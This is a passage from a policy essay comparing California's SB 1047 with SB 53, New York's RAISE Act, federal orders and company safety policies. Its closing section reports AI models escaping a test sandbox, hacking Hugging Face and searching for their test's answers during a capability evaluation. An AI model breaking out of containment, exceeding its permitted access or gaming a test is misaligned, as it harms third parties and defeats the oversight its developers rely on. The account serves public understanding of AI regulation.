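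After the veto, the group turned its outline into a bill. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, announced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department.

### The 72-hour rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, a federal law from 2022, requires companies in critical sectors to report a serious cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours of when they reasonably believe it happened. The agency had not finished the rule needed to bring this requirement into force when Wiener introduced SB 1047.

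The introduced bill gave AI developers the same 72 hours to report a safety incident, counted from when they learned of it or learned enough "to establish a reasonable belief" that it had occurred. The deadline and the starting point both match the federal law, which is evidence that the bill borrowed from it. However, the 72-hour deadline was already familiar from European data protection law, which has applied it to reports of personal data breaches since 2018.

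Under SB 1047, a developer had to report incidents "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", a phrase from California's data-breach law, which has been in force since 2003. The identical wording makes the state law a more likely source than the 2022 federal act. The drafters probably combined this phrase with a deadline that had become standard in cybersecurity. Neither committee's analysis mentions the 2022 act, and no other known document links it to the bill. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework is an even less likely source for the deadline, because it called for incident reporting without setting one.

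The two laws also cover different events. A cyber incident usually involves an attacker, while a developer would have had to report a model that behaved unsafely by itself. The definition in the introduced bill set no general minimum severity, so an employee opening a file of model weights without permission could have triggered a report to the state. In June the Assembly committee limited reports to incidents that "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. Legislators had dropped the data-breach phrase in an earlier amendment and kept only the 72-hour deadline.

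### CalCompute and the national research resource

The case for CalCompute, the bill's public computing cluster, was that universities could no longer afford to study the largest models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a Washington Post article reporting that Meta aimed to buy 350,000 AI chips, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68. The article also reported that industry produced 32 significant machine-learning models in 2022, while universities produced three.

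The 2020 law that led to NIST's risk framework also set up a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers access to computing power and data. The CREATE AI Act, introduced in July 2023, would have established the resource permanently under the National Science Foundation. In his 2023 order, Biden told the foundation to start a pilot, and it did so in January 2024, two weeks before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

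The federal plan predates even SB 294, which already included CalCompute in September 2023. But the bill's text doesn't mention a federal model for the cluster, and the committee defended CalCompute without mentioning the national resource. The closest connection is that the Post article quoted Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had served on the federal task force. That shows a shared concern about academic research but not a shared draft, so the evidence for a link is again only that the two proposals resemble each other.

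The national pilot pooled computing and other resources from federal agencies and private companies, whereas CalCompute was to include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", with staff to run it and help people use it. Wiener wanted it to serve startups and community groups as well as researchers, and the bill focused it particularly on the safe deployment of large models.

SB 1047 did not guarantee that anyone would build the cluster. Consultants from national laboratories, public universities and elsewhere would first have studied the existing cloud market, how to choose projects and how the cluster might affect the state's workforce. This part of the bill would have taken effect only if the Legislature funded it in a budget. The state could also have accepted private donations, which worried the Future of Life Institute because the most likely donors were the companies the bill would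 regulate. The institute asked for limits on donors and a preference for public money.

CalCompute, the bill's public computing cluster, was popular even with the bill's opponents. The Chamber of Progress praised it while attacking nearly everything else in SB 1047. By June, Wiener had agreed to work on moving CalCompute from the Department of Technology to California's university system.

### Licensing returns in 2026

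In 2026, members of Congress revived several parts of SB 1047's approach in a federal proposal. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft released on 4 June, would require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. It would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The article reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

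Narrower bills followed. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a 25 June bill that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, much as SB 1047's first version did through annual certifications. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a month later Ted Lieu, a Californian Democrat, sponsored a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. SB 1047 had required developers to build a way to shut a model down, but left the power to order a shutdown to the courts.

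By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) noted that the draft would override state AI laws. Under such a blocking power, a company may release a model unless the government objects, so it is not quite a licensing requirement.

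Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This is closer to what Altman asked for in 2023, and to the Romney group's framework, than to any version of SB 1047. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) suggests that a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models, but it sets no binding safety standards.

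Neither bill had become law as of 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Both would put the regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

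## What would have changed when the borrowed rules became legal duties

A developer that broke its own safety policy in 2024 risked little more than bad publicity. Under SB 1047, the same lapse would have violated state law, and California's Attorney General could have sued even if the model had harmed nobody.

### Four kinds of rule compared

The table sets the final text of SB 1047 beside the 2023 order, the July 2023 commitments and the company policies as first published.

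| | 2023 order | Voluntary commitments | Company policies | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers of the largest models, and owners of large clusters | Companies that signed, in honour only | The company that wrote the policy | Every developer of a covered model, plus cluster operators and auditors |
| What triggers the duty | More than 10^26 operations, until Commerce set a better test | A major release more powerful than the current frontier | The company's own test results and schedule | More than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million |
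| What must be done | Report training plans, security and test results | Test, protect weights, publish reports | Test, add safeguards, pause or hold back a model | Write and follow a protocol, take reasonable care, withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
| Who judges | Commerce Department | The company and public opinion | The company's officers and board | The developer, then an auditor, the Attorney General and the courts |
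| Who can change the rule | The president, and Commerce on technical conditions | The White House and the signatories | The company | The Legislature, and a state agency on operation counts |
| What follows a breach | Possible prosecution for refusing to report | Bad publicity, or a consumer protection case | The same | A court order, with penalties and damages if there is harm |

Of the four, only SB 1047 would have let a court rule that a developer's safeguards were inadequate. The other three all changed without a vote in any legislature.

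### What the Defense Production Act allowed

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Presidents have mostly used it to make manufacturers fill government orders first. The reporting duty in Biden's order relied on section 705, a less familiar part of the act, which lets the president demand reports and records from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that spends $100 million on a training run, but the threat of prison would matter more to its executives.

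Section 705 of the Defense Production Act let the Commerce Department ask whether a developer had found a dangerous capability, but not require the developer to look for one or delay a release. Critics also objected that Congress had written the act to secure military supplies, and that using it to demand test results for commercial software stretched it too far. No court settled the question before Trump revoked Biden's order. California did not need a wartime statute, because states have a general power to protect public safety.

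### How far consumer law reaches a broken promise

The law can already enforce some voluntary promises. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long used it against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A statement is deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A company that told customers it had tested a model for biological risk, when it had not, would be an obvious target for the FTC.

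The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company later breaks it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation from the start.

But a company can endanger people without misleading them. A company that announces it is dropping a test, and then drops it, has deceived nobody. A promise to "work toward" sharing information is hard to break. Most victims of an engineered pathogen would never have read the developer's policy or bought its product, so a law against misleading customers is poorly suited to their case.

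In a letter to Newsom on 21 August 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote that "nothing prevents companies from making misleading statements" about their protocols. That was an overstatement, given the consumer laws. The bill's clause on false statements would have added little to those laws, because it banned false or materially misleading statements about a protocol only if they already violated another provision of state law. The duty to publish the protocol and implement it "as written" would have mattered much more, because it would have made breaking the promise unlawful whether or not anyone had relied on it.

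### Penalties, injunctions and damages

Between March and August, legislators swapped the conditions for penalties and injunctions. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the March version let the Attorney General seek a penalty without showing harm. The maximum was 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, was available only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. These terms were the same in the California Legislature's June analysis, but it noted that Wiener had agreed to restructure enforcement.

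The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), allowed a percentage penalty only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat, but set no such condition for injunctions. Any bodily injury, property damage or theft caused by the violation counted as harm, even if it was not one of the bill's catastrophes. The sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presented the limit on penalties as an answer to concerns about "premature enforcement".

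Legislators also narrowed the costs to which the percentages applied. The earlier measure, development cost, could have included data, equipment and failed experiments. The final version counted only the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices. For a developer that spent $150 million on the training run and $50 million on other non-labour costs, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have fallen from $20 million to $15 million.

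The Attorney General could also have sought damages, punitive damages and legal fees. The March version provided damages for "persons aggrieved", but the final text does not specify who would receive the money. The final bill gave injured people no new right to sue, so they would have relied on California's general negligence law, which the bill preserved. It would have voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. Courts could have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying.

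For cluster operators, legislators replaced the awkward penalty based on a customer's spending with penalties capped at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations. The same clause covered auditors, but it seems to cite the wrong paragraph. It refers to the developer's duty to publish the audit report, when legislators presumably meant the ban on misrepresentations by auditors. The error would have mattered little, because the clause separately covered auditors who broke the rules deliberately or recklessly.

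### Perjury, whistleblowers and audits

By June, the bill required a chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify the company's compliance every year under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California. The August amendments removed the reference to perjury and turned the certificates into "statements of compliance" addressed to the Attorney General. The officer would still have had to assess what critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them. The statement would also have had to describe how the officer had checked the company's compliance.

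Amendments expanded the bill's whistleblower protections while reducing its penalties. The March version protected employees who told the Attorney General that their company was breaking the act. The final version also protected reports to the Labor Commissioner, and it let employees report any model that they reasonably believed posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. Unlike the bill's other safety duties, the whistleblower protections extended to models below the computing threshold, if the company also had a covered model.

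Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter. The Assembly's privacy committee began its June analysis with an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome the financial incentive to avoid oversight.

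An auditor's report would have had to list any violations and assess whether the staff responsible for compliance had enough authority. But Anthropic pointed out that the developer would not have had to follow the auditor's recommendations. The audit would mostly have worked by giving the Attorney General evidence and the developer a reason to fix problems first.

### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

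The June text required a protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August, legislators changed the standard to "reasonable care". THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) describes the new standard as well established in common law, the law that courts develop through their decisions.

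The August version of the bill replaced the June standard of assurance about the model with a standard of care in the developer's conduct. A developer who took every sensible precaution might have failed the June standard, because tests miss things and the developer could still be unable to assure anyone that the model was safe. The same developer would have met the August standard. The final bill also kept a separate ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and that ban did not mention care. A court would probably have judged the risk by what the developer knew or should have known at release, but the bill did not specify this.

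To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how closely the developer had followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Two trade bodies, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association, still objected to what they called "perpetually uncertain liability" (SIIA and CTA, 2024). Doctors and drivers are held to the same standard, but they know roughly what it requires from decades of court decisions. AI developers would have had no such decisions to guide them at first.

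Others thought the amendments had severely weakened the bill. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), in *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog*, blamed the technology lobby. Their criticism was fair on penalties, since a careless developer could no longer be fined before anything went wrong. But the amended bill included a real power to seek an injunction before harm occurred, which the March version had lacked.

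### One skipped test under all four regimes

Suppose Newsom had signed SB 1047 and the 2023 order was still in force in 2026. A developer spends $150 million, at market prices, on computing to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The developer has promised in a published policy to test whether the model can coach a beginner in making a biological weapon, but it runs short of time, skips the test and releases the model that year.

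The executive order required developers to report test results but not to run any particular test, even after NIST had published its guidance. A developer that lied to the Commerce Department about running a test would have committed a crime.

If the developer had signed the 2023 commitments, it had probably broken one of them, because they covered biological risks. It could have argued that the scope clause excluded its model, which was no more powerful than the current frontier. Either way, the White House could not have penalized it.

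The developer had broken its own policy. Its board could have disciplined someone or withdrawn the model. The FTC or the Attorney General could have brought a deception case, and would have had a much better chance of winning if the company had advertised the test as complete.

If the test was in the protocol that SB 1047 required, the developer would have violated its duty to implement the protocol as written. That duty had no exception for reasonable departures, so a tight schedule would not have been a defence.

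If no harm followed and no threat was imminent, the developer would have owed no percentage penalty. The Attorney General could still have asked a court to order the developer to run the test, and perhaps to suspend the model until the developer did. The auditor would have had to record any violation it found, and an employee could have reported the lapse without waiting for the audit.

If a developer skipped a biological test and someone then used its model's coaching to make a pathogen that killed 30 people, the penalty could reach $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later violation involving a model with the same computing cost. But the Attorney General would have to show that the violation caused the deaths, which probably means proving that the test would have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have added safeguards or held the model back. If the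 attackers had instead used the model to break into a power grid, skipping the biological test would not have caused the damage, and the state would have had to base its case on a different violation.

A $15 million penalty is probably less than a leading developer would lose by delaying a major release for a month. Damages were the more serious threat because the bill did not cap them. Punitive damages were also possible, but California law reserves them for malice, oppression or fraud, and merely running out of time would not normally qualify.

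If researchers had shown after the release that the model readily gave such coaching, and its weights were already public, the Attorney General could have argued that the violation posed an imminent threat. The developer could then have faced the $15 million penalty before anyone was hurt.

### Was the bill unusually far-reaching?

The industry coalition told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that SB 1047 was "more far-reaching than anything seen to date" because its definition of a covered model took in "any fine-tuning by downstream customers and users". The final text largely removed the basis for this objection by making fine-tuners responsible only if they used a huge amount of computing at a cost of over $10 million.

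In August, a letter from a different coalition, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, revived the comparison, objecting that some of the bill's mandates exceeded even those of the European Union's AI Act. That is defensible for the shutdown capability and the yearly outside audit, but the European penalties are much heavier. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, without having to show harm. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is up to $300 million, or twenty times the maximum first penalty in the example above.

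The same letter, which the technology trade group NetChoice (2024) also published, made the more fundamental objection that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". On this view, the law should punish a person who uses a model to make a weapon, just as it punishes a criminal who uses a laptop to plan an attack.

Anthropic (2024) drew the opposite conclusion from the laptop comparison in a July letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. A laptop's manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent the attack, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help. Anthropic argued that developers therefore have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. The argument is strong for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. It is weaker once the developer has published the weights, because users can train the refusals away, although the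 developer still chose to publish the weights.

### Anthropic's case against enforcement before harm

In July, Anthropic supported the bill's aims but opposed its text. Its main objection was that the state could impose large penalties over the contents of a safety protocol before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that AI safety still required original research, so rules that might suit a mature industry did not suit this one. Its own executives had spent months drafting a scaling policy, and applying the policy to a single product launch had exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic worried that a state agency with no experience of building AI models might require the wrong safety methods.

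Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a protocol, follow it and be honest about it, but could decide what it contained. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

Anthropic wrote in August that legislators had adopted many of its amendments and rejected many others.

| Anthropic's request in July | Final text |
|---|---|
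| No penalties over a protocol's contents before harm, except for an imminent catastrophic risk | Largely accepted, though injunctions remained |
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Accepted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Accepted, with some powers moved to another agency |
| Remove references to perjury | Accepted |
| Remove the rules on uniform pricing | Accepted |
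| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the Division | Accepted, with a copy to the Attorney General |
| Remove the checks on cloud customers | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents, up from 72 hours | Rejected |
| Limit whistleblowing to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Rejected |
| Drop the open category of critical harm | Rejected |

The Commerce Department had only proposed its rule on customer checks. Anthropic was therefore wrong to argue for removing the bill's checks on the grounds that they duplicated "existing federal requirements".

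Deterrence has two weaknesses that Anthropic did not fully answer. A company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of liability is weakest for the largest harms. Anthropic also saw it as an advantage that sceptics could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril", but most of the peril would fall on other people. Enforcement before harm occurs is meant for such cases, and regulators inspect aircraft for the same reason.

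By August, Anthropic thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried that state rules for auditors could bring back prescriptive enforcement indirectly, and that the Attorney General might overuse injunctions. The company had an interest in the outcome, since it already had a scaling policy and the bill would have made its rivals adopt one, but its account of how hard such policies are to apply is just as useful.

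### State or federal law

OpenAI opposed the bill on the same day that Anthropic gave it cautious approval. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons risks were a matter of national security, which federal agencies with the right expertise could best handle. It said that states and Washington would weaken each other by competing for scarce specialists, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and help China. OpenAI thought states should deal with subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

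Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision in its letter, according to a copy of his press release on Longterm Wiki. This was nearly true, since OpenAI objected mainly to who would enforce the rules. OpenAI also wrote that it had signed on to an executive order that "included a series of voluntary commitments", but the commitments were separate from the order. The federal bills OpenAI endorsed would have supported the AI Safety Institute, research computing and education, but none would have required developers to test their models.

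The congressional opposition came from Wiener's own party. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote in a letter of 7 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), that the bill based liability on guidance that "does not yet exist". A week later, she and seven other California Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. In their letter, quoted by Government Technology, they called this request "somewhat unusual". They also argued that the bill relied on standards still in development, as Roll Call reported in *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

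Lofgren was right that the standards were immature, but she wrote that the bill required firms to "adhere" to them. Since June, the bill had only required firms to consider the standards. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener pointed out that NIST had just published a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful models.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), writing after the August amendments, made the better argument for federal action. They acknowledged that they had often defended California's privacy and clean air laws against Congress, but thought the national interest was greater here. They wanted federal rules on the physical tools needed to make weapons. They also noted that anyone in California could download model weights that a developer had published in another state.

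Wiener's letter had partly answered this by stressing that the duties applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it trained its models, so leaving the state would not have been enough to escape them. A developer with no Californian business could still have published its weights freely, but few companies able to spend $100 million on a training run would give up a market that size. The controls on physical tools would also have been useful, but they would have done nothing against cyberattacks, and Congress could have passed them alongside SB 1047.

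The final bill also did not apply where federal law overrode it, and it excused a developer from duties that strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

The main dispute was whether Congress would act. Wiener wrote that, apart from the TikTok ban, it had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks". Anthropic agreed that, in theory, national security might belong with the federal government, but doubted Congress would act in time. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren said in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, then asked the members who had sought the veto to pass the parts of the bill they had praised, including whistleblower protection, as MacKenzie reported in *ARI Urges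 California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*. More than two years later, Congress has not passed a law imposing comparable duties on frontier developers.

OpenAI has since softened its position that California should stay out of frontier safety. In an August 2025 letter to the state, OpenAI (2025) asked California to avoid duplicating the European code of practice, which the company intended to sign, and pointed to its testing agreement with the federal government.

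### Would companies promise less?

A legal duty to follow its own protocol gives a company a reason to promise less in it. Suppose Company A's protocol promises ten tests and it runs nine, while Company B promises five and runs all five. Company A would have violated SB 1047 even though it tested its model more thoroughly, and its lawyers would probably advise it to promise fewer tests next time.

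Anthropic warned of a version of this problem in August, saying that transparency rules alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices". The final bill partly guarded against it. Developers had to write a protocol describing measures that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care if carried out, and review it every year in light of industry best practices. Courts could also have compared Company B's protocol with Company A's.

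This safeguard had gaps. The comparison would have offered little protection if every leading company cut its promises at the same time. A company could also have kept its ambitious commitments in a voluntary policy and put only the minimum in its protocol. It could have removed a difficult test shortly before a release, as long as what remained still amounted to reasonable care.

Companies also weaken promises that no law enforces, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have pointed to less careful rivals when loosening their policies. A statute that also bound those rivals would have weakened that reason for cutting promises, though it would have given company lawyers a different reason to cut them.

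## The same precedents in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 1047 never took effect, so it provides no evidence of whether companies promise less once a law holds them to their promises. Two later laws can begin to provide that evidence. Newsom signed Wiener's follow-up bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators in both states kept the borrowed rules on written plans and reporting but dropped those that would have let a state challenge a company's safeguards or its decision to release a model.

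### What the two laws kept

The table compares SB 1047's final text with the enacted laws, as they appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
| Money test | Training cost over $100 million | Developer's revenue over $500 million, for the main duties | As in SB 53 |
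| Written plan | Protocol that would satisfy reasonable care | Framework whose content the company chooses | As in SB 53, but "in detail" |
| National and industry standards | Consider them | Describe how the framework incorporates them | As in SB 53 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown capability and yearly audit | Yes | No | No |
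| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, mainly for safety staff | No |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of computing cost, then 30, after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the shutdown duty, the safeguards before training, the audits, the 72-hour deadline and the percentage penalties among SB 1047's most controversial provisions, and SB 53 has none of them. SB 53 also drops the checks on cloud customers, which are not on that list, although SB 1047's drafters had copied more federal wording there than almost anywhere else in the bill. SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is the one Anthropic unsuccessfully requested for SB 1047 in 2024.

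The text of SB 53 also gives better evidence than SB 1047's that the bill drew on company policies, which SB 1047 only resembled in structure. In SB 53, the Legislature found that the major developers had "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks" as a best practice, but that not all developers reported enough.

### The threshold without the price tag

The 2023 order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations" is now in the laws of two states, although Trump revoked the order eight months before Newsom signed SB 53. The new laws also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) towards the total. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tuned with another 3 × 10^25 is over the threshold.

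Legislators replaced SB 1047's cost test with a test of the developer's revenue, which removes the problem that falling chip prices would have caused. If California lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations, the law would cover more models regardless of the price of a chip-hour. But a new company with rich investors and no sales could train the world's most capable model without having to write a framework. SB 1047 would have covered that company once it spent $100 million on computing.

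Developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue one must still publish basic information about each new model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses in both laws mention only large developers, so a smaller one that ignores these duties faces no penalty under either clause.

In California, the Legislature, not an agency, decides whether to change the threshold. The Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, starting by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers could tell before training that a definition covered them, and whether outsiders could check this. Those criteria favour counting operations over testing for dangerous abilities.

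### A shorter list of harms

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

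SB 53's item on evading control is closer to the 2023 order than anything in SB 1047's list of harms, though the order did not require 50 casualties. Its cyberattack item is narrower than SB 1047's. If criminals used a model's precise instructions to black out a city, causing $2 billion of damage, SB 1047's definition could have covered the attack, but SB 53's probably does not, because humans directed it. Two related attacks that each did $600 million of damage would also fall short of SB 53's threshold, which applies to single incidents. SB 53 also drops SB 1047's open category for comparable harms.

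The new wording is clearer about expert coaching. SB 53 excludes information only if the public can already get it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer whose model turned fifty specialist papers into a lesson for a beginner would struggle to argue that the lesson was already public.

### Following a plan and having a good one

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include the capability thresholds it uses, the safeguards it applies, its review before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights, and changes to the framework. The list covers most of what METR wanted in a responsible scaling policy. The main omission is the point at which a company would pause.

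The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Suppose a company's framework calls for one biological test a year, run by its own staff, and lets the chief executive release a model whatever the result. If the framework addresses all ten subjects and the company follows it, it complies with SB 53. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued in court that the plan fell short of reasonable care, and the ban on release would have applied regardless of the plan.

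California's Attorney General can still object that a framework is incomplete, because SB 53 penalises failure to publish a "compliant document". That objection is easier to make in New York, where a framework must describe each subject "in detail". Neither law penalises a framework that is complete but weak. The California Legislature found that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but it left that duty to existing negligence law.

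The result resembles Anthropic's 2024 proposal without its second half, a rule making the quality of the protocol count after a catastrophe.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 on violations that harm nobody. A developer that spends $150 million on computing and skips a biological test promised in its framework could owe up to $1 million. SB 1047 would have allowed no percentage penalty without harm or an imminent threat. But $1 million is less than 1 per cent of what that developer spent on computing, and SB 53 does not raise the maximum if people die. It also has no injunction clause for safety violations, although the Attorney General could probably seek an injunction under other state law. SB 53's ban on misleading statements is stronger than SB 1047's because it applies even if the statement breaks no other law, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

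The duty on outside standards has weakened at every stage, from "implement" in February 2024 to "consider" that summer and "describe" now. A company could comply by explaining that it incorporates few standards and why. SB 53 treats federal rules more carefully in its section on incidents, which allows California's Office of Emergency Services to let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. The office must withdraw that option if the federal rule no longer meets this test, so Washington cannot weaken California's requirement by loosening the federal one.

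*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, defends the approach. It argues that governments risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait, so a law that produces evidence is a sensible first step. Companies design their own practices, and public bodies check their claims. The checking is underdeveloped in SB 53, which requires no audit and gives officials no express power to inspect a company. The report itself concludes that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

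### How New York dropped the ban on release

New York's legislators first passed a bill much closer to SB 1047. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the June 2025 version required a "safety and security protocol" and forbade large developers to deploy a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also had a rule, absent from SB 1047, that covered some models trained to imitate a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

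Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the act's text with language that follows SB 53 almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that it cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The final law omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

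New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, counted from much the same point as in the bill Wiener introduced in 2024.

The final law also goes beyond SB 53 in its administration. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules, including additional reporting requirements. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners, and it must pay a share of the office's costs. The New York State Senate text sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file. The filing requirement is registration rather than licensing, because the office does not assess whether the model is safe.

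### Legal frameworks and voluntary policies

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and describes how the company rates models' abilities, protects their weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that describes what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

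Anthropic also wrote that SB 53 ensures companies cannot abandon such commitments "quietly". That is true of commitments in the framework the law requires, because a company must publish and justify any material change to it within 30 days, though it needs nobody's approval. The rule does not obviously cover voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, Anthropic changed that policy to drop its general promise to pause training. SB 53 would have required a published justification only if the change also affected the company's legally required framework.

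The separation has limits because SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and a detailed voluntary policy could meet that definition whatever its title. The ban on misleading statements also covers everything a developer claims about its management of catastrophic risk, so Anthropic would risk violating it by claiming to follow its voluntary policy while ignoring that policy. Anthropic's two documents show that a company can separate its legal obligations from its voluntary goals, but they don't show that the law led Anthropic to promise less.

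### The attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking. The models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and searched for the answers to their test.

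At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one from theft of or tampering with a model's weights and the other from loss of control over the model. A third requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the attack, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

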